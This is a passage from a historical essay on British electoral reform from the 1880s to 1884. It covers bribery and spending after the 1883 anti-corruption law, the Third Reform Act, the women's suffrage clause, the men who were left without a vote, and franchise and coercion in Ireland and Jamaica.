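Camp, Dixit and Stokes (2014), in *Catalyst or Cause?*, try to explain why MPs finally acted against corruption after putting up with it for decades. In their model, parties hire local agents to hand out bribes because the agents have information about voters that the parties lack. The agents are expensive, and both parties may be better off without them, but neither can safely stop using them while the other continues. A law with heavy penalties lets both stop at once. This fits Conservative leaders' support for a Liberal bill and the complaints of candidates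 who felt they had to spend fortunes.

### Whether the law or larger electorates ended bribery

Figures in Rix (2025), *A ‘revolution’ in electioneering?*, show that spending fell sharply at the next general election and stayed low. A pound was worth 20 shillings (s.), and a shilling 12 pence (d.).

| General election | Candidates' declared spending | Cost per vote cast |
|---|---|---|
| 1880 | £1,737,300 | 18s. 9d. |
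| 1885 | £1,026,646 | 4s. 5d. |
| 1892 | £958,532 | 4s. 1d. |
| 1906 | £1,166,859 | 4s. 1¼d. |
| December 1910 | £978,312 | 3s. 8d. |

Much of the fall in the cost per vote came from the larger electorate. Voters cast about two and a half times as many votes in 1885 as in 1880, so the cost would have dropped to about 7s. 6d. even if candidates had spent the same total. Total spending also fell by two-fifths, which is better evidence of the law's effect because MPs had expected a larger electorate to make elections more expensive.

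A by-election at York in November 1883 separates the two causes better, because it came after the new Act but before the franchise changed. The candidates spent just over a tenth of what the 1880 contest there had cost, though some small-scale bribery continued. But York is only one place, and its candidates knew they were being watched in the Act's first English test.

Aidt and Jensen (2016), in *From Open to Secret Ballot*, give more weight to social change, arguing that rising incomes, the growth of towns and better education had already reduced vote buying, which made secret voting easier to adopt. These changes may explain a gradual decline, but not why spending fell so abruptly after 1883.

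The 1867 Act had more than doubled the borough electorate, yet corruption was still widespread thirteen years later. This counts against the simplest version of Lizzeri and Persico's theory, in which bribery stops winning elections once enough people can vote. The abolition of many small boroughs in 1885 helped, but the law seems to have been the main cause of the sudden change.

Bribery continued. Courts unseated 25 MPs for corrupt or illegal practices between 1885 and 1911, and about 500 people took part in corruption at Worcester in 1906. Election petitions were expensive, and where both parties had bribed voters, neither wanted an inquiry. Wealthy men could also spend money on constituents between elections, which Labour candidates could not afford to do. Rix quotes a Conservative MP who complained in 1897 that whenever a farm animal died, constituents expected their member to help pay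 for a new one.

### When a tenant could vote against his landlord

From 1832, a craftsman in a large town could often vote as he pleased if no single employer or landlord dominated the place. Most tenant farmers gained that freedom with the secret ballot, which they first used at a general election in 1874. Moore's view therefore fits the counties before then much better than the towns or the later period. The share of men with the vote overstates how widely power had spread before 1872.

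Voters kept electing aristocrats after the ballot became secret in 1872. By 1880, after two general elections by secret ballot, more than a quarter of MPs were still baronets or the sons of peers. One reason is that MPs had no salary until 1911, so few people without private money could stand. Another is that many voters liked having a lord as their member. The Spectator thought that no law could remove "the popular reverence for rank", but also that about half of the aristocratic MPs held their seats because they promised to lead public opinion rather than resist it. After 1872, landowners who wanted to keep a county seat had much more reason to make the same promise.

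The order of the reforms mattered most to farm labourers. Voting was already secret when they first took part in 1885, so they could keep their choice of candidate from the farmer who employed them and the squire who owned their cottage.

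## The 1884 Act and who still had no vote

By 1884 few politicians openly opposed giving farm labourers the vote, and the parties fought mainly over constituency boundaries. The Act they passed still left every woman and at least three men in ten without the vote.

### The quarrel over seats

When Gladstone introduced the bill in February 1884, he said little about whether the new voters were fit to vote. According to Hansard, he thought Parliament had settled that in 1867 by enfranchising the same kinds of men in the towns. Many small boroughs were really villages, so some farm workers were voting already.

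He left the distribution of seats for a later bill. He reminded MPs that in 1831–32 the committee stage had taken three nights on the franchise and 24 on seats. He feared that MPs who disliked what a new map did to their own areas would vote against the wider franchise to block the map.

The Conservatives wanted the wider franchise and the redistribution of seats passed together. If labourers and miners voted in the old county seats, the Liberals might win a large majority and then draw the new map alone. On 8 July the House of Lords refused the bill a second reading by 205 votes to 146. According to Hansard, the peers resolved that they were prepared to accept "the principles of representation contained in this Bill", but only as part of a scheme that dealt with seats.

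Liberals spent the summer and autumn denouncing the Lords. The Spectator reported a count of 239 Liberal meetings and 78 Conservative ones by late August. It also reported a crowd of about 30,000 at Dunfermline in Scotland. In October about 80,000 people gathered in Hyde Park, according to the Evening Post's *Cable News*.

The party leaders settled the matter in private that November. Lord Salisbury, who led the Conservatives in the Lords, agreed to let the franchise bill through, and the government agreed to follow it with a redistribution of seats that both sides had approved. Spartacus Educational's *1885 Reform Act* describes Sir Charles Dilke, a Radical minister, as the key figure in the talks with Salisbury. The franchise bill became law in December, and the redistribution became law in 1885.

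Boroughs with fewer than 15,000 people lost their separate members and joined the surrounding counties. Boroughs with 15,000 to 50,000 people had one member each. Parliament divided the counties and the largest towns into single-member seats, and according to UK Parliament's *Third Reform Act 1884*, only 23 constituencies still elected two members.

This change went further than Liberal ministers had planned. In February Gladstone had said he did not favour electoral districts or seats based purely on population. The Spectator noted that Lord Kimberley, presenting the bill to the Lords in July, had made a point of attacking equal districts. Salisbury was happier with single-member seats because they separated middle-class suburbs, where Conservatives could win, from the working-class areas around them.

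### Why the Act passed

Party rivalry best explains the 1884 Act. The Liberals had promised the reform at the previous election and expected to gain from it. They did well in the English counties at the 1885 election. The Conservatives dropped their opposition once they had a share in redrawing the constituencies. Disraeli had wanted the same control over seats in 1867.

Acemoglu and Robinson put more weight on the protests. They quote the historian Hayes, who thought events in mid-November reflected "the importance of the battle out of doors". Kimberley had also warned the peers in July that rejecting such a moderate bill might stir up revolutionary feeling.

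But the largest demonstrations came after the Commons had passed the bill, so they cannot explain why the government introduced it. They may have made the Lords more willing to settle, although the peers had already accepted the bill's principles in July and were holding out for a say in how seats were redistributed.

Basu and colleagues probably go too far the other way in saying the reform succeeded "without much popular pressure", since a crowd of 80,000 in a park was considerable pressure. Chadwick's *The Role of Redistribution in the Making of the Third Reform Act* (1976) makes the fairest comparison, noting that there was less agitation outside Parliament than in 1831–32 or 1866–67. Adelman adds in *House of Lords* that the debates of 1884–85 were less concerned with fundamental principles than those of 1866.

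The debate was thin partly because hardly anyone would argue openly for keeping labourers out. Gladstone remarked that the bill's opponents found it "difficult to show their colours" on the franchise and preferred to talk about seats. Some opponents may have come to believe that labourers deserved the vote, while others may have seen the danger of insulting men who would probably be voting soon.

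### Woodall's clause

Gladstone said the main idea of his bill was to give every householder a vote. Several hundred thousand householders were women, mostly widows and single women who paid rates in their own names. They could already vote for town councils, school boards and the boards that ran poor relief. In June William Woodall, a Liberal MP, proposed a clause under which masculine words in the voting laws would also apply to women.

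Gladstone told MPs that if they passed the clause, the government would take no further responsibility for the bill. The clause lost by 271 votes to 135. The Women's Suffrage Journal, which the campaigner Lydia Becker edited, compared the result with a vote on women's suffrage the year before, when the parties had let their members vote freely. The figures include tellers, the MPs who count the votes. Home Rulers were Irish MPs who wanted self-government for Ireland.

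| Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 1883, free vote | 84 Liberals, 19 Conservatives, 13 Home Rulers | 51 Liberals, 78 Conservatives, 3 Home Rulers |
| 1884, with the government opposed | 31 Liberals, 98 Conservatives, 8 Home Rulers | 236 Liberals, 27 Conservatives, 9 Home Rulers |

The Journal counted 104 known supporters of women's suffrage who voted with the government, and calculated that the clause would have passed by 239 to 167 if they had voted for it.

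That calculation assumes that all 98 Conservatives who backed the clause would have done so in a free vote, which is doubtful because only 19 had supported the idea a year earlier. If 37 of the 98 had voted against it instead, the clause would still have failed. According to Hansard, one Liberal who favoured votes for women told the Commons that Conservative support was "a trick and a trap" meant to destroy the bill.

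But some Conservatives had their own reason to support it. Lord John Manners quoted a Lincolnshire farming expert who thought it unjust that a woman farming 500 acres should have no vote when her labourers did. Another argued that since the bill would give the vote to masses of men without property, Parliament should also give it to women who had some.

The Liberal John Morley gave the most candid defence of the government's position. He said that anyone who insisted on the clause was prepared to leave 2,000,000 men without the vote unless some 500,000 women got it too. His argument depended on Gladstone's threat, since the government itself had made MPs choose between votes for the men and votes for the women.

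Opponents also feared that the clause would lead to votes for wives. One Liberal predicted that Parliament could not exclude them for long once it removed the bar on women.

### The men the rules left out

Estimates of the share of men without a vote after 1884 range from about 30 to 45 per cent. South West Heritage Trust's *Electoral registers* and History & Policy both put it at around 40 per cent. Many of these men had no vote because they did not head a household, and not all of them were poor.

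| Group | Why they had no vote |
|---|---|
| Grown sons living with their parents | The father counted as the householder |
| Live-in servants and farmhands | Their employer was the householder |
| Soldiers in barracks | A bed in a barrack room was not a separate dwelling |
| Lodgers in cheap rooms | The rooms had to be worth £10 a year unfurnished |
| Men who had moved recently | Householders and lodgers needed twelve months' residence |
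| Men on poor relief | Accepting relief during the qualifying year cost a man his vote |

The right to vote still depended heavily on living arrangements. Gladstone explained that under the new service franchise, a man housed by his employer could vote only if nobody with a better claim to be the householder lived there too. A gardener in a cottage on an estate therefore qualified, while a butler who slept in the main house did not, even if he earned more. A son living at home could qualify as a lodger if he rented a room of sufficient value from his father.

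Lodgers needed rooms worth £10 a year unfurnished, or about 3s. 10d. a week, which ruled out many single rooms. In 1885 Parliament slightly relaxed the rule disqualifying men who had received poor relief, exempting those who had received only medical treatment.

### How a man got on the register

Even a man who met these conditions could not vote until his name was on the electoral register, which officials revised once a year. The qualifying year ended on 15 July, and the new register took effect the following January.

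A carpenter who moved into good lodgings in Leeds on 1 August 1890 would have been about two weeks short of the required twelve months on 15 July 1891, so he would have had to wait for the next year's register. He would have completed a full qualifying year in July 1892, but the register for that year was already fixed, so he would have missed the general election held that month.

He then had to submit a claim. Officials listed householders automatically from the rate books, but a lodger had to apply every year. A party agent who thought the carpenter would vote for the other side could object. The carpenter might lose a day's pay defending his claim before a revising barrister, a lawyer who settled disputed entries in the autumn. If he won, he could vote from 1 January 1893, twenty-nine months after he moved in. If he had arrived three weeks earlier, he could have voted a year sooner.

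A lodger who moved across the street in the spring of 1892 had to start his qualifying period again, whereas a householder who moved within the same borough could add the two periods together. Householders also lost their place if they crossed a constituency boundary, and the 1885 map created many new boundaries inside large towns and counties.

Gladstone had hoped for more. He told the Commons that he wanted a "self-acting" register for householders and other occupiers, because the state, rather than the voter, should have to prove a man's right to vote. Lodgers still had to prove their right themselves.

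### Men with several votes

A man of property could vote in every constituency where he qualified. A merchant might have one vote for his house, another for his office in the city, a third for land in a neighbouring county and a fourth as a university graduate. Polling was spread over several weeks, so he had time to travel to each.

Gladstone kept these votes because he thought attacking them would defeat the bill. Landowners did not have to live near their land to vote there, and he estimated that about one county voter in eleven was a non-resident. In one county he knew of, it was one in four. Many of these men must also have had a vote elsewhere, though not all did.

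Parties also manufactured such votes by dividing a property among their supporters. Gladstone had a photograph of an unimpressive building with one occupier and 45 owners, each of whom had a vote for his share. The bill restricted new votes of this kind but let existing holders keep theirs.

In the years before the First World War, about half a million people were plural voters, on a register of nearly eight million names. Morris (1921), in *Parliamentary Franchise Reform in England from 1885 to 1918*, covers the attempts to abolish plural voting, including a Liberal bill of 1906 that the Commons passed and the Lords rejected.

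Half a million extra votes could decide close contests, particularly in county seats next to large towns. They also inflate the electorate figures, as duplicate names did in 1847. If the names on the register equalled 60 per cent of adult men, and one name in fourteen was a duplicate, only about 56 per cent of men had a vote. This could explain most of the gap between the two estimates for 1885, 60 per cent from LSE and 55 per cent from Basu and colleagues.

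### Class or age

Historians disagree about whether these rules excluded the working class or mainly the young. Neal Blewett argued in the 1960s that the system was biased against working men. Colin Matthew, Ross McKibbin and John Kay developed this case in a 1976 essay, which Davis summarises in *The Enfranchisement of the Urban Poor in Late-Victorian Britain*. They estimated that about 30 per cent of men were excluded and argued that most of these men were working class. They also showed that the share of men on the register was lowest in industrial boroughs and highest in prosperous county towns. In their view, these missing voters help to explain why the Labour Party grew so quickly after the 1918 Act gave them the vote.

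Duncan Tanner replied in the 1980s that the rules mainly excluded young, unmarried men of every class. Neither a bank clerk nor a labourer could vote if he lived with his parents. According to History & Policy, some of the excluded were unmarried middle-class men living in lodgings or with their families.

Most of the excluded were working class, but this does not by itself show bias against workers, because most men were working class. If four-fifths of all men were workers, a rule that excluded men at random would produce a group that was four-fifths workers. The contrast between towns is better evidence of bias, because registration was lower where industry was concentrated. But industrial towns also attracted young single men and had many people moving in and out, so Tanner's explanation could also account for the pattern.

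Following individual men over time could test Tanner's view against Blewett's. If Tanner is right, most working men gained the vote when they married and rented a house, so the rules worked rather like a high voting age, whereas Blewett's view implies that many never gained it or kept losing it. Probably both happened, since a clerk could expect to become a settled householder, but a docker who moved his family whenever work ran out, and took poor relief in a bad winter, might be off the register for much of his life.

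## Ireland and Jamaica under the same Parliament

On 17 February 1866 Parliament suspended habeas corpus in Ireland, passing the bill through both Houses in one day. Eleven days later the Commons debated the last stage of a bill to end elected government in Jamaica. On 12 March the government asked leave to introduce its bill to give more working men the vote, and the next day, according to Hansard, the Lords took up the Jamaica bill.

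The Reform Acts show how the leading power treated people in Britain, most of whom accepted its rule. Many people in Ireland and Jamaica did not accept it, or had good reason not to. If British rulers shared power only where they had to, we would expect them to have behaved differently there.

### The vote Ireland lost in 1829

After the Act of Union of 1801, Ireland sent 100 members to the Commons in London. Catholics, about four-fifths of the Irish population, could vote but could not sit in Parliament. To vote in the counties, a man needed a freehold worth forty shillings a year, as in England, but in Ireland a lease for life counted as a freehold. Landlords had created many of these leaseholding voters and expected to control them.

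In 1828 the Catholic barrister Daniel O'Connell stood for election in County Clare. The forty-shilling freeholders elected him, voting in public against their landlords' wishes. Wellington's government feared civil war if it kept him out of his seat, so it agreed to Catholic emancipation, which let Catholics sit in Parliament and hold most public offices. Peel, then Home Secretary, brought in the emancipation bill on 10 March 1829. Hansard records a second bill on the same day, which raised the property qualification for voting in Irish counties from forty shillings to £10.

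Peel argued that the freeholders were unfit to vote. By his figures, 19,205 of the 23,700 men registered in one county since 1823 could not write their names. In a report reproduced by the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition, an online archive of periodicals, a speaker who wanted emancipation accepted the loss of these votes as "the high price" of it. Barr, in *The Irish Reform Act of 1868*, says the purpose of removing them was to limit Catholic political power. The number of county voters fell from about 216,000 to perhaps 37,000, so about five in six lost the vote.

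This was large-scale backsliding by a government that no foreign rival threatened. It also complicates the threat-of-revolution theory, because ministers gave way to a threat but then took the vote from the people whose votes had created it. Emancipation mainly benefited Catholics rich enough to stand for Parliament or enter the professions, and the small tenants who had risked eviction in Clare gained little from it.

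### Ireland's slow return to equal terms

The Irish Reform Act of 1832 gave the borough vote to £10 householders, as in England, and the county vote to some leaseholders. It did not restore the vote to the forty-shilling freeholders. Barr cites these ratios of voters to inhabitants after the three Reform Acts of that year.

| | Counties | Boroughs |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 1 in 24 | 1 in 17 |
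| Scotland | 1 in 45 | 1 in 27 |
| Ireland | 1 in 116 | 1 in 26 |

Roughly one in six adult men could vote in English and Welsh counties, compared with one in 29 in Irish counties, where most Irish people lived.

The Irish electorate then shrank. Landlords granted fewer leases, partly for political reasons, and the Famine of the late 1840s sped up the decline. Antrim had 4,032 voters in 1837 and 1,314 in 1849, according to figures in Hansard. Only 250 people voted at one election in County Meath. Bright told the Commons that Ireland's electorate had been "virtually extinguished".

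In 1850 Russell's government replaced the old Irish voting tests with a simpler one, based on the rateable value of the property a man occupied. The bill set the county threshold at £8. The Lords raised it to £15, which would have reduced the projected electorate from 264,180 to 144,263, according to an estimate in Hansard. Parliament settled on £12 in the counties and £8 in the boroughs.

The electorate after the Act probably totalled 163,546. Barr gives this figure as the number of voters the Act added, but also says that one in 40 inhabitants could vote after the Act, which is roughly 163,000 people in a population of about 6.5 million.

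This rule was more generous to tenants than England's, where until 1867 a county tenant had to pay £50 a year in rent to vote. But Ireland's lower threshold admitted a smaller share of men than England's rules did, because most Irish farms were small and poor, and because England still had its forty-shilling freeholders, who made up most of its county voters.

No mass movement forced Parliament to act in 1850. A small nationalist rising had failed two years earlier, and famine had exhausted Ireland. Russell seems to have acted mainly because Ireland had so few voters that its elections were becoming an embarrassment.

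For the next eighteen years Irish reform depended on English reform. Barr describes general agreement that any change in Britain needed an Irish counterpart, but little enthusiasm in Ireland for one. The Irish Reform League, founded in Dublin in November 1866, wanted votes for all men. It soon lost the support of the Catholic hierarchy, whose priority was to end the privileges of the Protestant Church of Ireland. The only large demonstration took place in Belfast in June 1867. About 4,000 people attended, and two-thirds of them were Orangemen, members of a Protestant society loyal to the Crown.

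The next day Disraeli postponed the Irish bill. He blamed a "feeling of distrust and danger" stirred up from abroad, meaning the Fenians, a secret republican society that had attempted a rising in March. Barr doubts this explanation, because the government had crushed the rising months before. Disraeli more probably feared that Irish Conservatives would desert him over an Irish bill while he was still trying to pass the English one.

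The Act that followed in 1868 gave the vote to men in Irish boroughs who occupied property rated above £4, although English boroughs no longer had a minimum. The threshold stayed at £12 in the Irish counties, after the Commons voted 241 to 205 against lowering it to £8. The Act also kept the rule that a voter must have paid his rates, which Lord Mayo, the minister in charge, expected to help the Conservatives.

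The number of Irish borough voters rose from 30,673 in 1865 to 45,625 in 1868, an increase of 49 per cent, compared with 152 per cent in the boroughs of Great Britain. Belfast, where many working men were Protestants who supported British rule, accounted for 8,753 of the 14,952 new voters. The number of voters in the other Irish boroughs rose by only about 23 per cent. Mayo had not planned for Belfast to gain so much, since he expected only 9,313 new voters in the whole country. By Spychal's estimates, at most 15.9 per cent of Irish men were on the register in 1868, compared with 39.2 per cent in Wales.

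Ireland got the same voting rules as Britain in 1884, when the Commons rejected an attempt to leave it out of the reform bill. The Irish electorate roughly tripled, to more than 700,000. At the general election of 1885 the Irish Parliamentary Party won 85 of Ireland's 103 seats and one in Liverpool. Its leader, Charles Stewart Parnell, demanded self-government, or Home Rule. The Liberals had 86 more seats than the Conservatives, the same number Parnell controlled, so he could deny either party a majority.

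Gladstone introduced a Home Rule Bill the following spring, and the Commons defeated it by 30 votes. The wider franchise had made the Irish demand impossible to ignore, but most of the MPs who voted on the bill represented English constituencies.

### A police force under Dublin's control

In English towns, councils elected by taxpayers ran the new police forces of the 1830s, but in 1836 Parliament put the Irish county police under a single inspector general, who answered to the government in Dublin. The men carried firearms and lived in barracks, and from 1846 the Treasury in London paid the whole cost. Queen Victoria renamed the force the Royal Irish Constabulary in 1867, after it had helped put down the Fenians.

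Ireland had a far smaller electorate than England but got a larger and better-armed police force. This limits Cox and colleagues' argument that police became acceptable once taxpayers controlled the government, though it does not refute it for England. A government could build a strong police force without widening the vote if taxpayers elsewhere paid for it and local people had no power to refuse it.

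### How the 1881 Coercion Act worked

The Coercion Acts gave the Irish government exceptional powers of arrest, detention or trial. Michael Farrell, an Irish civil rights campaigner, counted 105 such Acts between 1801 and 1921, though the total depends on whether renewals count separately. The table gives the main examples from Dorney's *Trampling the rights of a free people*. The powers listed for the 1882 Act come from UK Parliament's *Prevention of Crime (Ireland) Act 1882*.

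| Measure | Main power |
|---|---|
| Insurrection Act, in force at intervals from 1796 to 1825 | Curfews, searches without a warrant and trial without a jury in "disturbed" districts |
| Suppression of Disturbances Act, 1833 | Trial by court martial in disturbed districts |
| Suspension of habeas corpus, 1848–49 and 1866–69 | Imprisonment without trial |
| Peace Preservation Act, 1870 | Detention of witnesses until they testified |
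| Protection of Person and Property Act, 1881 | Imprisonment on suspicion |
| Prevention of Crime Act, 1882 | Trial of serious crimes by three judges without a jury |
| Coercion Act, 1887 | Imprisonment by magistrates without a jury, and bans on associations |

Parliament last suspended habeas corpus in Britain in 1817. In 1848 it suspended habeas corpus in Ireland, but did not do so in Britain against the Chartists.

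Gladstone's Liberal government passed the 1881 Act three years before it gave Irish labourers the vote. The Act targeted the Land League, which organised tenants to resist evictions and high rents during an agricultural depression. Members withheld rent and refused all dealings with anyone who took over an evicted family's farm. Some people also attacked landlords, agents and cattle.

If the police suspected a farmer of threatening a neighbour who had taken such a farm, the Lord Lieutenant, the Crown's representative in Ireland, could sign a warrant declaring him "reasonably suspected", provided the farmer lived in a district the government had named. The police could then hold him without bail, and no court could try or release him unless the Lord Lieutenant allowed it.

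A judge could not ask whether the suspicion was reasonable either, because the UK Parliament's *Bill for better Protection of Persons and Property in Ireland* made the warrant "conclusive evidence" that the arrest was lawful. A farmer arrested on 1 June 1881 could therefore spend sixteen months in prison, until the Act expired on 30 September 1882, without hearing any evidence against him.

The Act contained some safeguards. Prisoners had the status of people awaiting trial, not of convicts, and the government had to give Parliament a monthly list of their names and the grounds for each arrest. Ministers also had to review each case every three months, but the officials who reviewed the arrests had also ordered them. A man could stay in prison because of unrest among his neighbours. According to Hansard, the Chief Secretary, the minister responsible for Ireland, told the Commons in June 1882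 that early release depended mainly on how it would affect "the state of the district".

The government arrested 987 people under the Act, by its own count in Hansard, compared with 1,217 under the suspension of 1866. Parnell was arrested under the Act although he was an MP. The Act did not quickly restore order. Reported "outrages" rose from 2,585 in 1880, before it passed, to 4,439 in 1881, according to Dorney.

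The Irish members delayed the bill but could not stop it. They kept the Commons sitting for 41 hours until the Speaker ended the debate on his own authority, which no Speaker had done before. Outside Parliament, the tenants had more success. The Land Act of 1881 let them ask a tribunal to set a fair rent, and in 1882 the government released Parnell and agreed to help tenants behind with their rent. Gladstone combined repression with concession, as Grey's government had in England in 1830–32, but the concessions in Ireland were about land, and the wider vote came later.

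### Jamaica's assembly and its few voters

Jamaica's elected assembly dated from the 1660s and controlled the colony's taxes. Planters dominated it and, even after slavery ended, represented very few people. At the 1861 census Jamaica had about 441,000 inhabitants, about 346,000 of them Black, 81,000 of mixed race and 14,000 white. Fewer than 2,000 people, or less than one in 200, could vote.

Until 1830 the law barred free Black and mixed-race men from voting or sitting in the assembly, even if they owned property. Most other Jamaicans were enslaved and owned no land. After full emancipation in 1838, freed people began to acquire land. Across the British Caribbean a man could typically vote if he owned ten acres (Dippel 2013, *The Transmission of Colonial Institutions*), so the electorate could grow without any change in the law. In Jamaica, Baptist ministers encouraged their congregations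 to buy land and register to vote. Planters in the region tried to slow this by evicting smallholders, taxing small plots and setting high prices for Crown land.

By 1852 Black and mixed-race men held 36 per cent of the assembly's seats, according to the African Caribbean Institute of Jamaica's *NO VOTE, NO SAY! DISENFRANCISEMENT*, and their numbers kept growing. Their interests differed from those of the planters, who wanted low taxes and cheap labour and could pay privately for schooling and medical care. Many freed people wanted public schools and land of their own, which would have let them leave the plantations.

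### Morant Bay

In October 1865, after drought and rising food prices, a dispute over a squatter on an abandoned plantation led to a clash at the courthouse in Morant Bay, in eastern Jamaica. When the police tried to arrest Paul Bogle, a Black Baptist deacon and landowner, his supporters drove them off. On 11 October Bogle led several hundred people into the town. Volunteer militiamen fired on them, and the crowd set fire to the courthouse. About 25 people died that day, most of them officials and militiamen.

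The governor, Edward John Eyre, declared martial law in the surrounding county. Soldiers met no organised resistance, but for a month they shot people or hanged them after brief courts martial. A royal commission later counted 439 dead and found that soldiers had flogged at least 600 people, some of them women, and burned 1,000 homes.

The best-known victim was George William Gordon, a mixed-race landowner and member of the assembly who had often criticised Eyre. Eyre had him arrested in Kingston, where martial law did not apply, and taken by ship to Morant Bay. A court martial there convicted him of treason on weak evidence, and soldiers hanged him. Non-white men held more than a third of the assembly's seats by then, but this did not protect even a member from the governor.

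### Why the assembly abolished itself

Eyre then urged the assembly to give up its powers, and it did before the end of the year. Thomas (2025), a curator at the National Museum Jamaica, says the members no longer believed they could keep order. The African Caribbean Institute puts more weight on their fear of the growing Black middle class, and says they wanted Britain to protect them from the Black majority.

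London also encouraged them. According to Hansard, Edward Cardwell, the Colonial Secretary, told the Commons in February 1866 that the assembly had at first voted only to remodel itself, and had gone further after hearing from him. Cardwell had proposed a bill to widen the Irish franchise six years earlier, as Chief Secretary for Ireland, but for Jamaica he proposed a Crown Colony, ruled by a governor and an appointed council that answered to London.

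In the Lords, a supporter of the change complained that Jamaica's old assembly "does not at all represent the population of the island". That week, Gladstone used a similar complaint to argue for giving more people the vote in Britain. Nobody in power proposed widening the vote in Jamaica. According to Hansard, one MP said that representative institutions there "could never be re-established".

Other islands did the same, so fear after a rebellion is unlikely to be the full explanation. Of the fourteen old elected assemblies in Britain's Caribbean colonies, Dippel finds that eleven voted between 1854 and 1877 either to abolish themselves or to let the Crown appoint most of their members. Grenada's reformed assembly first met in February 1876 and announced that it had passed a bill to abolish itself.

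Dippel tested whether the assemblies gave up power because planters were losing control of elections. The records do not give members' race, so Dippel used the share of seats that went to someone new at each election. When that share rose by 10 percentage points, the yearly chance that an assembly would give up power rose by about one percentage point. That is a large increase over the average of about 2.5 per cent a year (11 cases in 437 yearly observations). The chance also rose with the number of registered voters.

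The result held after Dippel allowed for the example set by neighbouring colonies and for London's desire for more control after the Indian rebellion of 1857. However, it comes from an unfinished draft, and new members were not always Black or opposed to the planters. The exceptions, Barbados, the Bahamas and Bermuda, make the result more convincing because the old elite kept their assemblies where they had less reason to expect defeat. Barbados was so crowded that freed people could get little land, and therefore few votes, and the Bahamas and Bermuda had much larger white populations.

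The planters lost little influence when they gave up the assembly. Twenty years after the change, more than 80 per cent of the appointed legislators in these colonies came from families that had sat in the elected assemblies. Governors who wanted a pleasant posting had reason to stay friendly with the planters. In Tobago, appointed members who disliked a proposed land tax got the governor's salary cut instead. Spending on education fell, although London had promised that Crown rule would bring more schools. Some freed people may have accepted the change because of that promise, or because Parliament, not the planters, had ended slavery.

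Dippel calls the episode a "falsification test", in a loose sense, for theories of why elites extend the vote. Planters and freed people had almost no common interest in public spending, apart from roads, so Lizzeri and Persico's reason for reform was missing. The planters did fear revolt, and Dippel suggests this fear might have forced them to accept a wider electorate if they had not had the option of Crown rule.

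The planters had that option because Britain was powerful. They were too few to hold down more than nine-tenths of the population by themselves, but they could hand over the government to a state with a navy and a regular army. In the later version of Acemoglu's model, an elite extends the vote only if it would lose too much by using force, and in Jamaica Britain supplied the force. This is the most direct evidence in the British case that supremacy can help an oligarchy survive.

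### The quarrel over Eyre

News of the killings divided the British public. Some greeted Eyre as the saviour of the island's white population, but others wanted him tried for murder. The government suspended him and appointed the royal commission. In 1866 the commission praised his speed in stopping the rebellion but condemned the executions as too frequent and the house-burning as cruel, and Eyre lost his post.

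Mill thought this was not enough. From the summer of 1866 he led the Jamaica Committee, which tried to prosecute Eyre for Gordon's death. Bright and the scientists Charles Darwin and Thomas Huxley supported the committee. Mill was mainly concerned with the rule of law. If a governor could have a critic taken out of reach of the civil courts and hanged, no British subject was safe from an official who declared an emergency. Frederic Harrison, a lawyer on the committee, warned that what officials did in a colony they might do next in Ireland and later in England.

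The essayist Thomas Carlyle led the campaign to defend Eyre, with support from Charles Dickens, John Ruskin and Alfred Tennyson. Carlyle admired strong rulers and thought Eyre had saved Jamaica from massacre. He had argued since 1849 that Black people in the West Indies should be forced to work, first in an essay that Mill attacked at the time. Carlyle also despised the campaign for a wider vote in Britain, and compared the 1867 Act to going over Niagara Falls.

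The two disputes partly overlapped. Working-class reformers burned an effigy of Eyre in London in September 1866, a few weeks after the crowd broke into Hyde Park. But Mill's committee wanted Eyre put on trial and did not seek votes for Black Jamaicans.

In 1868 a grand jury in London refused to send Eyre for trial, and a civil case failed because the Jamaican assembly had passed an Act protecting him before it dissolved. Parliament later paid his legal costs, and he received a pension. Eyre's critics were numerous and eminent enough to end his career, but the people his soldiers had flogged could not vote against a government that let the matter drop.

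### The return of elections in 1884

Jamaica regained some elected representation in the year of the third Reform Act. Nine elected members joined a council in which the governor and the members he appointed could outvote them. The governor would normally give way if enough elected members opposed a measure, but he could overrule them on matters he considered of paramount importance.

According to Hansard, a supporter of the change said in a debate that year that one of his opponents' arguments was that the people of Jamaica had abolished their own constitution and so had no right to ask for it back. But fewer than 2,000 people had been able to vote for the assembly that abolished it. The African Caribbean Institute says Black voters dominated within two years of the return of elections, but this did not give them political or economic power.

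### Whether leverage in London explains the difference

Ireland and Jamaica suggest that a dominant state can restrict political rights wherever its subjects have too little leverage over the central government. Black Jamaicans had no MPs and could not threaten Britain itself. The Irish freeholders of 1829 briefly frightened ministers, but they could not stop Parliament from taking away their votes once Catholic emancipation had calmed the country.

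Lack of leverage does not explain everything. Parliament widened the Irish franchise in 1850, when Ireland was at its weakest. In the 1840s and 1850s it also let settlers in Canada, Australia and New Zealand run their own affairs through elected assemblies, though they, like Jamaicans, had no MPs in London. Settlers could make themselves hard to govern, as Canadian rebels had shown in 1837, but so could Jamaicans. The clearest difference is race. Most voters in the settler colonies were white, while democracy in Jamaica would have put a white minority under a Black majority.

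Irish history after 1850 fits a more hopeful explanation, that the rules at home gradually spread to other territories. Ministers felt obliged to produce an Irish bill whenever they reformed the English franchise, and by 1884 the two countries had the same voting terms. Ministers extended the Irish vote knowing that many of the new voters would support Parnell. A government that only wanted to keep power in Ireland would have left the property threshold for county voters at £12.

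But Parliament extended the vote to Ireland more readily than other rights. The 1882 Act, which allowed trial without a jury, was still in force when Irish labourers gained the vote. In 1887, after those labourers had helped elect 85 supporters of Home Rule, a Conservative government passed another Coercion Act. Irish voters could choose their MPs on the same terms as British voters, but only about one in seven MPs were Irish, and Parliament could still suspend their constituents' rights.

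The spread of the vote also stopped at the boundary of the United Kingdom. Ireland had seats in the Commons, and its MPs' votes mattered to parties competing for office, while Jamaica had no seats there. Party rivalry, the best explanation for the Acts of 1867 and 1884, therefore gave politicians a reason to consider Irish voters but not Jamaican ones. Jamaica, the colony most like Ireland in its poverty and unrest, got a governor with an appointed council, and London kept final authority even after elections returned.

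## Universal male suffrage under Napoleon III

Nearly every man in France had a vote between 1852 and 1870, but it was limited in much the same way as in Jamaica after elections returned there in 1884, when the governor could overrule the elected members. France's ruler, Napoleon III, was Louis Napoleon Bonaparte, a nephew of the first Napoleon. France was not the leading power, so its history offers little evidence about the effects of supremacy. But in the mid-1860s it had about seven times as many registered voters as the United Kingdom and a much weaker parliament, so the comparison shows that a country can have far more voters while their votes carry less power.

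### How Frenchmen lost the vote and got it back

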